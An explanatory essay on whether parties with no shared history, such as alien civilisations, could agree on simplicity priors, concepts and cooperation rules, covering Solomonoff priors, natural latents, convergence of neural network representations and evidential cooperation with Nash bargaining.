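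In an interview with Space.com, *'Arrival', AI and Alien Math*, Wolfram suggested that something like a programming language would be better than mathematics for talking to aliens. The sender would still have to choose a language. *Would aliens understand lambda calculus* (2018) argues that the idea of a subject having foundations is rooted in our culture, so aliens might not look for the most fundamental language as we would.

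### Measuring simplicity

"Choose the simplest option" would be an excellent rule for strangers if they could agree on what is simple. Computer scientists can measure simplicity precisely, but the measure depends on a choice of language. A universal machine is a computer or programming language that can run any program written for any other, given a suitable translator. The description length of x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A million zeros have a short description, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results.

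Description length leads to a rule for prediction called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, after the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and then adds up the weights of all the programs that print x:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), where the sum runs over every program p that makes U print x.

This is the probability that U would print x if someone chose its program by flipping coins. To predict what comes after 0101, we compare the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1.

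Another universal machine, V, would give different description lengths, but the invariance theorem limits the difference:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The number c depends on the two machines but not on x. A translator that makes U behave like V, placed in front of the shortest program for x on V, gives a program for x on U. The translator adds the same number of bits whatever x is. A second translator makes V behave like U, and c is the length of the longer translator.

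Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which is mainly about agents who might exploit the prior, imagines a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. Written this way, a long program could be nearly ten times longer, but the programmer can avoid most of the repetition with "exec", a command that runs any text in quotation marks as ordinary Python. Typing "exec" in the new language takes 40 letters, and the brackets and quotation marks bring the total to 44 characters. Even a program of a million characters therefore needs only about 44 more. For a program that just prints "Hello, world!", using "exec" is one character shorter than typing the repeated letters.

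The constant can also be enormous. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), describes two universal machines: an ordinary one, U_nice, and a strange one, U_bad, which has the results of a million coin flips built in. If its program is a single 0, U_bad prints all million results. If the program starts with a 1, U_bad runs the rest as U_nice would. The million results therefore have a description length of 1 bit on U_bad but about a million bits on U_nice. Any other output needs at most one more bit on U_bad than on U_nice.

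Real programming languages differ less than this, but still by a lot. Conway's Game of Life is a well-known cellular automaton on a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Programmers have competed to write it in as few characters as possible. Xu lists programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. A byte is 8 bits, and each extra bit halves the weight, which gives:

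| Length in bytes | Length in bits | Weight compared with the 6-byte program |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 1 |
| 32 | 256 | 2^−208, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 39 | 312 | 2^−264, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| 96 | 768 | 2^−720, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹⁷ |

The shortest and longest programs differ in length by 720 bits, so the Game of Life would get 2^720 times as much weight in one language as in the other. The exact figures are not very meaningful, because someone may find shorter programs and, according to a friend of Xu's, the 6-byte program contains only about 4 bytes of information. But a language can make almost anything short by including a command for it, so there is no obvious limit to how much the weights can differ between languages.

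Two strangers can make the same choice even if descriptions are much longer in one's language than in the other's. Suppose they have to choose the simpler of two rules, and in the first stranger's language the Game of Life takes 48 bits and the other rule takes 60. If the rules take 768 and 780 bits in the second stranger's language, both strangers will choose the Game of Life and give it 2^12 times as much weight as the other rule. But if the other rule takes only 700 bits in the second language, they will choose differently. The invariance theorem guarantees agreement only if one option is simpler by more than 2c bits in one of the languages. Frequencies, units and coordinate systems have short descriptions, so the lengths of those descriptions will often differ by much less than that.

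### The search for a natural machine

Most people would agree that U_bad is unnatural, and Müller tried to turn this intuition into a definition. He noticed that U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single 1, while U_nice needs about a million bits of instructions to imitate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally the ones that are hard to imitate.

To test this, Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. Each bit can make the machine behave like a different one, so the process moves randomly from machine to machine. If it eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural each machine is, without anyone choosing a starting machine.

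Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities shows that a process that enters the chain has at least about a 29% chance of following it forever. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

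The underlying problem is relabelling symmetry, as in the lever game. If we scramble the outputs of all universal machines by the same reversible rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, the machines are still universal and can imitate each other exactly as easily as before. A method based only on how machines imitate each other therefore can't distinguish the original outputs from the scrambled ones. It would have to make infinitely many outputs equally probable, which is impossible because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity.

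Müller concludes that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will fail too, because people can always describe the same objects in different ways. For example, one physicist might describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, and another might start with their speeds. His method works for some smaller families of machines, where it can remove part of the arbitrariness, such as a preference for 10111 over 01000. But every such family has relabelled versions that work equally well, so strangers would have to agree on a family first.

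This argument treats machines as purely mathematical objects. Strangers in the same universe might also consider which computer is easiest to build or uses the least energy, just as they can use radioactive cobalt to tell left from right. These physical criteria could rule out U_bad, but they might still leave several reasonable candidates, as they do for units of measurement.

One could also pick a familiar machine and accept only machines that can translate to and from it with short programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of the familiar machine. The paper also constructs machines that can make an agent behave terribly even though their translators are fairly short.

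### When more data helps

The usual defence of the universal prior is that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. If a program generates a sequence of digits, a predictor using any universal prior will make a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant.

For example, suppose one stranger's language gives the correct theory 2^720 times less weight, relative to its main rival, than the other stranger's language does. If each observation is twice as likely under the correct theory as under the rival, 720 observations make up the difference. Two astronomers who have watched the same sky for centuries may therefore make nearly the same predictions, even if they started with very different ideas of what is simple.

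This doesn't help strangers who must choose before they have much evidence, or whose theories fit all the evidence so far. One language might have a short word for Goodman's "tottom", which means top before a certain time and bottom after it. No observation before that time can show whether "top" or "tottom" is the better word for predicting what comes next.

Agents who choose their own evidence may never correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter showed this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior to work out which actions will bring the most reward in the long run. They built a universal prior that gives most of its weight to a world where everything is normal as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but where it never gets any reward again if it does anything else.

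Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that the prior puts about 99% of its weight on the trap. The agent then expects less than 0.01 from leaving the policy, since the trap would give it no reward. So it will stay with a policy that earns only 0.02, even if another action would actually earn 1. As long as it stays, it observes the same things whether or not the trap is real, so it never finds evidence against the trap. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent that has to predict binary digits gets only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

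Making the agent explore more can reduce this problem. The problem also disappears in prediction tasks if the agent cares only about its next reward, because threats about the future then have no effect. But there is no invariance theorem for agents like AIXI, so two such agents with different universal machines could behave differently forever.

The defence has another weakness, which affects passive observers too. The guarantee that predictions will converge applies only to the exact universal prior, which no program can calculate. Any real mind has to use an approximation, for example by ignoring programs that run for too long.

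An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why. Given any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a program can calculate which binary digit the method rates as more likely to come next and output the other one. Repeating this produces a sequence that the method never learns to predict. Another method may learn that sequence easily and fail on a different one. Two approximations can therefore disagree forever, and the same evidence can even increase their disagreement. They would be sure to converge if both ruled out the same sequences from the start, but strangers would then have to share that assumption too.

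Even if strangers agreed on every prediction, they might not share a notation. Two civilisations could predict every eclipse equally well while using languages in which different programs are the shortest. Neither could learn which language the other uses by watching more eclipses.

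## Whether separate learners form the same concepts

Two civilisations that predict eclipses equally well may still use different concepts to describe the sky. One might think of the Moon as a single object that changes shape, while the other has a separate concept for each phase. If minds that learn from the same world usually form the same concepts, those without shared history have a better chance of predicting each other's choices, because they are at least choosing among the same options.

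### Quine, Davidson and Eklund on translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that several translations of an unknown language could fit everything its speakers ever say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He imagined a linguist who hears the speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit", which are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could do so in a way that suits either reading.

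Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued in a 1974 essay that there is a limit to how foreign a language can be. We can begin to interpret speakers only by assuming that most of what they believe about their surroundings is true. If we could translate nothing at all, we would have no reason to think they were speaking. He therefore thought the idea of a completely untranslatable way of seeing the world made no sense. He accepted that several translations might work equally well, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures.

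Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, thinks that a language could be stranger than any we know. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2024 book *Alien Structure* opens with the example of an explorer who returns from a planet whose inhabitants are as advanced as we are but have no nouns, verbs or adjectives. They learned our language but found it incredible that the world could contain what our sentences describe. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), Eklund calls one language alien relative to another if it has extra kinds of expression, not just extra words. His main argument is that it would be a miracle if every possible kind were already familiar to us. Someone could reply that human languages can describe anything that any language can, even if we lack the mental abilities to understand some descriptions.

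These views lead to different predictions about strangers. If Quine is right, we could talk to them successfully forever, though no fact would settle whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts. Davidson would expect us to translate much of any language we recognise as one, though we might mistake a real language for noise. Eklund would expect some of their sentences to have no equivalent in our language. None of the three views gives us a reason to think we could name a stranger's concepts before hearing from them.

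### A theorem about shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when translation between minds with different concepts is certain to be possible. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the two sets with a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature behind a series of thermometer readings.

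Alice's latent, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ explains the whole connection between the two sets. For anyone who knows Λ, seeing one set gives no further help in predicting the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The other is redundancy, which means that either set is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

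Suppose a tank of water is at a whole-number temperature from 20 to 29 degrees. Alice and Bob see 800 readings from a poor thermometer, each typically wrong by 2 degrees. The average of 400 readings is typically wrong by 2/√400 = 0.1 degrees, so rounding it to the nearest degree gives the wrong temperature less than once in a million times. The temperature can therefore be determined from either half of the readings, so it satisfies redundancy almost perfectly. It also satisfies mediation, because the errors in the two halves are unrelated.

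Now suppose Bob explains the readings with a concept that doesn't distinguish 24 from 25 degrees. Even when we know the water is at one of these two temperatures, if the first half of the readings averages 25, the second half is more likely to average 25 too. Bob's concept doesn't explain this connection, so it doesn't satisfy mediation. Any concept that does must distinguish all ten temperatures, and a translator could convert it into Alice's with a table.

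Wentworth and Lorell proved that, in general, if Alice uses a natural latent and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out Alice's. Bob's may contain additional information, so Alice's may not be enough to work out his. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

They also proved that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first half of the readings as his latent, since someone who already knows that half learns nothing new from seeing it again. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be deducible from the first half alone. Bob could equally have used the second half, so her latent must also be deducible from that half alone.

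The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. If the mediation condition for Bob's latent is off by ε bits and the redundancy condition for Alice's is off by δ bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Alice cares about whether a coin landed mostly heads in 1,000 flips, while Bob tracks the coin's exact bias. Seeing another 1,000 flips of the same coin leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer, so Bob's concept leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

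Alice can't work out Bob's labels from the theorem. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten labels to ten temperatures, so if all are equally likely, she needs 21.8 bits of information to identify Bob's. Alice may expect larger numbers to mean warmer water, but on Anders Celsius's original scale of 1742, water boiled at 0 and froze at 100. The theorem also doesn't solve Quine's puzzle. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always appear together, so a variable for one contains exactly the same information as a variable for the other.

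### Where the conditions fail

Many connections in the world have no natural latent. If Alice and Bob had only two thermometer readings, neither reading alone would be enough to determine the temperature reliably, so redundancy would fail. The heights of parents and their children are a more common case. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but we can't work out from either height alone a common factor that explains the whole connection. Two scientists could describe this connection with different latents, and the theorem would not guarantee a translation between them.

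Strangers may not meet the theorem's other assumptions either. The theorem requires them to make the same predictions about some of the same observations and to agree on how to divide those observations into parts. A species that relies on smell and one that relies on sight may have few observations in common. Even if a translation exists, the two sides still have to find out which words refer to which latents, as the readers of the interstellar messages did.

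Still, Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the observations, so it should suit any mind with limited capacity to store or transmit information. This part of their argument is an intuition rather than a theorem, but researchers can look for shared concepts in neural networks that different groups trained separately.

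### What neural networks learn in common

A neural network converts each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, with similar items usually close together. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both place the same items near each other, without knowing what the individual numbers mean.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is that a network that has to do more tasks has fewer suitable ways to represent the world. They measured agreement by finding the k nearest neighbours of each item in both networks and calculating the share that the networks have in common:

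overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k).

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with each other. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its map of the captions resembled the vision models' maps of the images.

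The agreement was far from complete. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model on 1,024 image–caption pairs. On average, the models shared 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours (an overlap of 0.135 for k = 10), compared with the 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In a small collection, both kinds of model match a car with the few other cars available. In a large one, the vision model might find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model might find captions about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest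 1% of the collection as neighbours, which suggests that images and text lead to similar broad categories but different finer distinctions.

Size can also make networks look more alike than they are. Larger networks score higher on some measures even when their embeddings are unrelated, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match between any two layers is more likely to be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by randomly shuffling which caption goes with which image and measuring how much agreement remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 on neighbour overlap.

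Researchers disagree about what this means. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that the convergence also extends to larger scales. They joined each network's items into a tree, using the shortest set of links that connects them all, and found that more capable models shared more links. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links only joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of agreement at larger scales.

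Shi and colleagues also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove or even reverse a trend, depending on how researchers combine a network's layers. They think that part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found came from testing finer distinctions in a larger collection. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, but all these studies are compatible with agreement on broad categories.

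### Translation without a dictionary

Different models' embeddings of text agree closely enough that a program can learn to translate between them without seeing any matching pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their program a million embeddings from each of two models, with no texts in common. They trained it to make translated embeddings resemble the second model's, to preserve the distances between embeddings, and to recover the original after translating an embedding there and back.

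The researchers then had the translator convert new embeddings and looked for the closest match to each one among the second model's embeddings of 8,192 texts. The closest match was the right text between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. A random guess would be right once in 8,192 attempts on average, so identifying the right text provides 13 bits of information.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, obtained similar or better results with a much simpler method, which also shows why translation is possible. The method sorts each model's embeddings into clusters and measures how similar those clusters are to one another. It then uses these similarities to match one model's clusters to the other's, much as someone could match two unlabeled maps of the same country by comparing the distances between towns. Finally, it looks for a rotation, or something close to one, that turns one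 model's embeddings into the other's.

The translations were less reliable outside familiar text. On medical records, the original program's success rate was 1% for some pairs of models. It ranged from 0% to 72% when one model was CLIP, which had also learned from images. In one test, reducing one model's sample from a million embeddings to 10,000 cut the success rate from 92% to 1%. Strangers would need a large sample of each other's embeddings to use such a method.

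### Same map, different coordinates

Jha and colleagues also compared embeddings without translating them. For models built on different earlier networks, the right text ranked first 0% of the time. Its average rank was about 4,100th out of 8,192, as expected from a random order. These models arranged texts similarly, but their coordinates had nothing in common, so nobody could have predicted one model's numbers from the other's without translation.

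Three of the models started from the same kind of network, BERT, and their developers then trained them separately. They could still match each other's texts 99% to 100% of the time without any translation, because their shared starting point had given them nearly compatible coordinates.

Learning more about the world does not generally remove this difference, because rotating all of a network's embeddings and making the opposite change in its final layer leaves its predictions unchanged. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe a theorem for a broad family of networks that includes many language models. Under a mild condition, if two such networks make exactly the same predictions, their embeddings differ only by a linear map, a transformation that can rotate and stretch the space. They then prove that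 this no longer holds if the predictions are only nearly the same, and that the embeddings may then be completely different.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a stronger result for networks that learn by matching different views of the same scene. Under certain conditions, two such networks trained on different kinds of data will learn the same embeddings up to a rotation. But there are infinitely many possible rotations. Even reordering the numbers in an embedding and changing some of their signs, which preserves every distance, produces many versions. Most of the models that Jha and colleagues tested use 768 numbers per embedding, so specifying one of these versions chosen at random would take about 7,000 bits. Shi and colleagues proved for one simple kind of network that the random starting values, rather than the data, can determine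 how the final embeddings are stretched.

Two strangers could avoid relying on coordinates by choosing something that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as the item with the most close neighbours. If their maps matched, both would find the same item without contact, just as two players can find the odd lever. But they would have to think of the same rule, and their maps would have to agree on fine details, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

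Another method is to describe each item by its similarity to each landmark in a list, as the Pioneer plaque gives the Sun's position relative to pulsars. Dar explains that this works for embeddings because similarities vary less between models than coordinates do. But both sides must use the same landmarks in the same order, so strangers would have to coordinate on the list first.

### What the networks already shared

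These networks were not independent of each other, because their developers often take training text from the same parts of the internet, as *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. This overlap probably also helped the language models in the matching games. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that large models cannot be trained on completely independent data, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open problem. Vision models are more independent of language models, but people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions to describe the pictures.

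Similar designs may also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models less similar, lowering their average CKA score from 0.864 to 0.612. But Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates CKA and some other measures, and *Displacement Geometry* found almost no similarity between untrained models with a different measure.

Brains provide a comparison that doesn't depend on computer design. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes embeddings learned from brain scans of people looking at photographs. A computer could translate one person's embeddings into another's using only rotations, without knowing which scans corresponded to the same picture. But the people had the same kind of brain and eyes, and had presumably seen many similar things.

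Even if networks with nothing in common formed matching maps, this would not settle what their concepts mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a network responds to horses and also to cows seen on dark nights. It could represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it could correctly represent anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark. Another network that responded the same way would match it perfectly in both cases, so the match would not show which interpretation is right. Similarly, in Quine's example, two people could both say "gavagai" at every rabbit without settling what the word means.

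## Cooperation between parties that never make contact

Some researchers think two civilisations could cooperate even if they never exchange a signal and so can't find out what each other's words mean. Each would do something to further the other's goals, without being able to check whether the other had done the same.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) set out the idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is to cooperate with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence of what similar reasoners choose. The world has to be large because the argument depends on there being many such reasoners, most of them too far away ever to reach us. They also have to care about places they will never see. Suppose that one civilisation wants less suffering everywhere and has almost eliminated it at home, while another wants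 more art everywhere and already has plenty. If each did some easy work for the other's cause, there would be less suffering and more art overall.

### A prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners

Suppose two people in separate rooms can each either keep $3 or give the other $6. They get $6 each if both give and $3 each if both keep. But whatever one player does, the other gets $3 more by keeping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and according to standard game theory, each player should keep the money.

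Now suppose the players think so alike that each expects the other to make the same choice 80% of the time. A player who gives can expect 0.8 × $6 = $4.80, while a player who keeps can expect $3 + 0.2 × $6 = $4.20. On this way of counting, giving is better. In general, Oesterheld shows that a player should give if

value of the gift > value of keeping / (P(other gives | I give) − P(other gives | I keep)).

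With 80% agreement, giving is the better choice only if the gift is worth more than 1/(0.8 − 0.2) = 5/3 times what the player could have kept. Here the gift is worth twice what the player could have kept, so giving is better if the players expect to agree more than 75% of the time.

Oesterheld doesn't expect distant strangers to be nearly this similar, so his argument relies on there being many of them. If our decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of a billion distant agents cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. The agents we help don't have to be the ones who help us, because our choice is evidence about everyone who reasons as we do.

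Contact could even make this kind of cooperation harder. In one of Oesterheld's examples, 20 people play a similar game by post, and a postal worker who can predict their choices tells each player what the others will do. Players then learn nothing more about the others from their own choice, so they lose this reason to give.

### Why causal decision theorists disagree

Causal decision theorists think we should judge an action only by its effects. A player's choice doesn't affect what happens in the other room, so keeping the money always leaves that player $3 richer. Giving may be evidence that the other player will give too, but it doesn't cause them to.

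Causal decision theorists often support this with medical examples. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and more likely to die of throat abscesses, while gum gives some protection against abscesses. Someone who chews gum is then more likely to have the gene, but giving up gum would only remove the protection. They think giving away the money to get good news about the other player is the same mistake.

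Oesterheld replies that the gene causes both the chewing and the illness, whereas two similar reasoners reach the same answer because they work through the same problem in the same way. Also, people who avoid gum only because they have read about the gene learn nothing from that choice about whether they carry it. This reply is convincing for near-copies, but it is much less clear that a human and a distant alien are working through the same problem in the same way.

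Philosophers disagree about a related puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side and about 20% took the other side, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take the causal side. If other civilisations are similarly divided, many will never attempt this kind of cooperation. The argument requires only that enough agents make decisions that correlate with ours. Those agents still have to work out what cooperating involves.

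### What the parties have to guess

Parties that never make contact must first guess who is taking part. Oesterheld lists five requirements. A participant must care about the state of the world and not only about its own conduct, care about regions where other participants live, have values that others can work out, be able to help others, and stand to gain from the exchange. A party that adds requirements to suit itself has reason to expect that others will do the same and exclude it. Oesterheld therefore suggests excluding only those who don't cooperate in this way at all.

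The parties must also guess what the others value. Oesterheld proposes studying how evolution and culture shape values and expects this to give at least weak evidence.

Finally, they need a compromise rule for choosing one division of gains among the many that would benefit everyone. People on Earth can often rely on a convention, such as driving on the right. Oesterheld compares distant parties to two people from unfamiliar societies who meet in a narrow alley and have no way of knowing on which side to pass.

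### One set of weights for everyone

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem. In the model, each party has a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes it prefers.

In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can divide their own between Alice's goals and Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one point. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units from one person give him √(2x) points. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 points and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

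Alice and Bob can both do better because the first units Alice spends on Bob's goals are worth much more to him than the last units he spends on them himself. Suppose Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3, leaving 11 units for Alice's goals. Alice gets 11 points and Bob gets √2 + √6, or about 3.86. If they each spend 2 units on Bob's goals instead, Alice still gets 11 points and Bob gets 4.

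The first plan wastes something because the two use different exchange rates. Alice acts as if a point for Bob were worth 1.4 of hers, while Bob acts as if it were worth 2.4. Treutlein proves that this happens in general. An outcome is efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. If utilities add up across regions and the parties' options vary smoothly, they can reach an efficient outcome only by all maximising the same weighted sum,

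w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the parties' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The result doesn't cover every set of values. For example, someone who cares about average happiness across all regions has a utility that doesn't add up in this way.

The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, since any positive weights lead to an efficient outcome. Giving every party a weight of 1 isn't necessarily fair, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Bob's points by 100 would describe the same preferences but make his goals dominate the sum.

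One solution is to normalise the utilities, or put them on a common scale, before adding them. We could rescale each party's utilities so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1, or so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. These methods give the parties' utilities different weights. The table applies both methods, and two rules from bargaining theory, to Alice and Bob. The variance row treats every way of dividing the resources as equally likely.

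| Rule | Weight of a point for Bob (Alice's = 1) | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | – | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| Add the points as they are | 1.00 | 14.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal variance | 2.50 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| Equal range | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.01 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Simply adding the points leaves Bob worse off than not cooperating, and equal variance leaves Alice worse off. Treutlein rejects variance normalisation because of cases like this, where a party expects to lose and so has no reason to take part. Equal range works here, but Oesterheld points out that it can badly disadvantage someone who cares mostly about one very rare outcome. On that person's scale, nearly everything else is close to 0, so the compromise would usually ignore their other wishes.

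### Nash's rule as a focal point

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that doesn't need a common scale. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. For Alice and Bob, that product is

(Alice's points − 10) × (Bob's points − 3.16).

If we multiplied all of Bob's points by 100, every possible product would become 100 times larger, so the same outcome would be best. Alice and Bob would still each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals.

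Treutlein argues that the Nash bargaining solution could be a focal point for distant parties. The rule is short, never leaves anyone worse off, and follows from several different sets of plausible axioms. One set requires that the outcome be efficient and that it stay the same when someone's utility is rescaled, the players' names are swapped, or options nobody would have chosen are removed. Models in which two people take turns making offers also lead to this outcome when the risk of talks breaking down is very small.

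The main rival to Nash's rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained. Treutlein finds the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms more contrived when there are more than two parties, and notes that Google Scholar searches return over ten times as many papers about Nash's rule. That count is weak evidence about which rule aliens would choose because, as Treutlein admits, Nash is more famous and published first.

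Even parties who settle on Nash's rule could apply it differently. They have to agree on what would happen without a deal, which Treutlein considers an open problem. One could assume that everyone would pursue their own goals, or that they would do whatever improved their bargaining position, including making threats. The assumption can change who benefits from cooperating. If Alice and Bob measured their gains from zero instead of from 10 and 3.16, the rule would give Alice 10 points and Bob 4.47, so Bob would get the entire benefit.

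They also have to agree on how to count the parties. Suppose three players can share a gain of 1, and two of them have identical values, so whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. Nash's rule gives the shared values 2/3 of the gain if we count three players, but 1/2 if we count the two as one. A civilisation that counts planets and one that counts value systems could therefore apply the same formula and get different results.

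The weights that parties choose can also depend on when they choose them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two people will control a machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Before they find out, both would happily agree to give all the cake to whoever likes that flavour more. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would prefer a different rule. So a party that chooses its weights before such a discovery may not match one that chooses afterwards.

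### When trying is worthwhile

Suppose two parties could act on either of two equally good agreements. One gives them 5 and 3 points, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If they act on different agreements, each gets 1 point, and if neither tries to cooperate, each gets 2. A party that considers both agreements equally likely expects 4 points from a match. With m as the match probability, trying therefore gives it an average of

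4m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 + 3m.

This is more than 2 only if m is above one-third.

Two parties who choose at random between two such agreements match half the time and average 2.5 points, so they should try to cooperate. If there were three agreements and nothing to distinguish them, the 1/n limit would reduce the match probability to one-third, and trying would be no better than not cooperating. With four, they would average only 1.75 points.

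The threshold is harder to reach if the parties must make the same guesses about who takes part, what everyone values and which rule to use. If these three matches are independent, each needs a probability of about 69%. Language models from different makers matched 52% of the time on open-ended questions. At that rate, all three guesses would match only 14% of the time.

But the threshold also depends on how bad a mismatch is. If a mismatch gave each party 1.9 points instead of 1, trying would be worthwhile whenever the match probability was above about 5%. Parties who can't improve their guesses may still be able to choose forms of cooperation in which wrong guesses do little harm.

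### Questions with only two answers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has looked for agreement on simpler matters than how to divide gains. In 2023 he argued for "acausal normalcy", where "acausal" means that no chain of cause and effect connects the parties. In some accounts, distant civilisations simulate each other to strike a deal, which would also expose them to manipulation. Critch thinks it would take much less effort to reason about which norms most civilisations would accept. He expects these to include familiar norms about respecting boundaries, such as not entering someone's territory without consent, because cells, bodies and countries all have boundaries that others can easily notice.

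*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) develops this into a coordination game in which members of a huge variety of successful civilisations answer "good" or "bad" to the same moral question, each trying to give the most common answer. Critch argues that they would call stealing bad, because any complex civilisation needs fairly stable expectations about who controls which resources, and it is hard to imagine one that openly approves of upsetting them. This difference between the two answers is easy to notice, so everyone can expect the others to notice it too. By similar reasoning, they would call mutually beneficial trade good.

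Critch also thinks that more participants make agreement easier. In a Paris version of Schelling's New York puzzle, both players probably think of the Eiffel Tower at noon, but neither wants to walk a long way and find no one there. Suppose ten strangers are also trying to join the largest group. The most popular place among twelve people is easier to predict than one person's choice, so each of them is more willing to go, and knowing this makes the others more willing too. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. It starts only if people are already confident enough about the leading answer.

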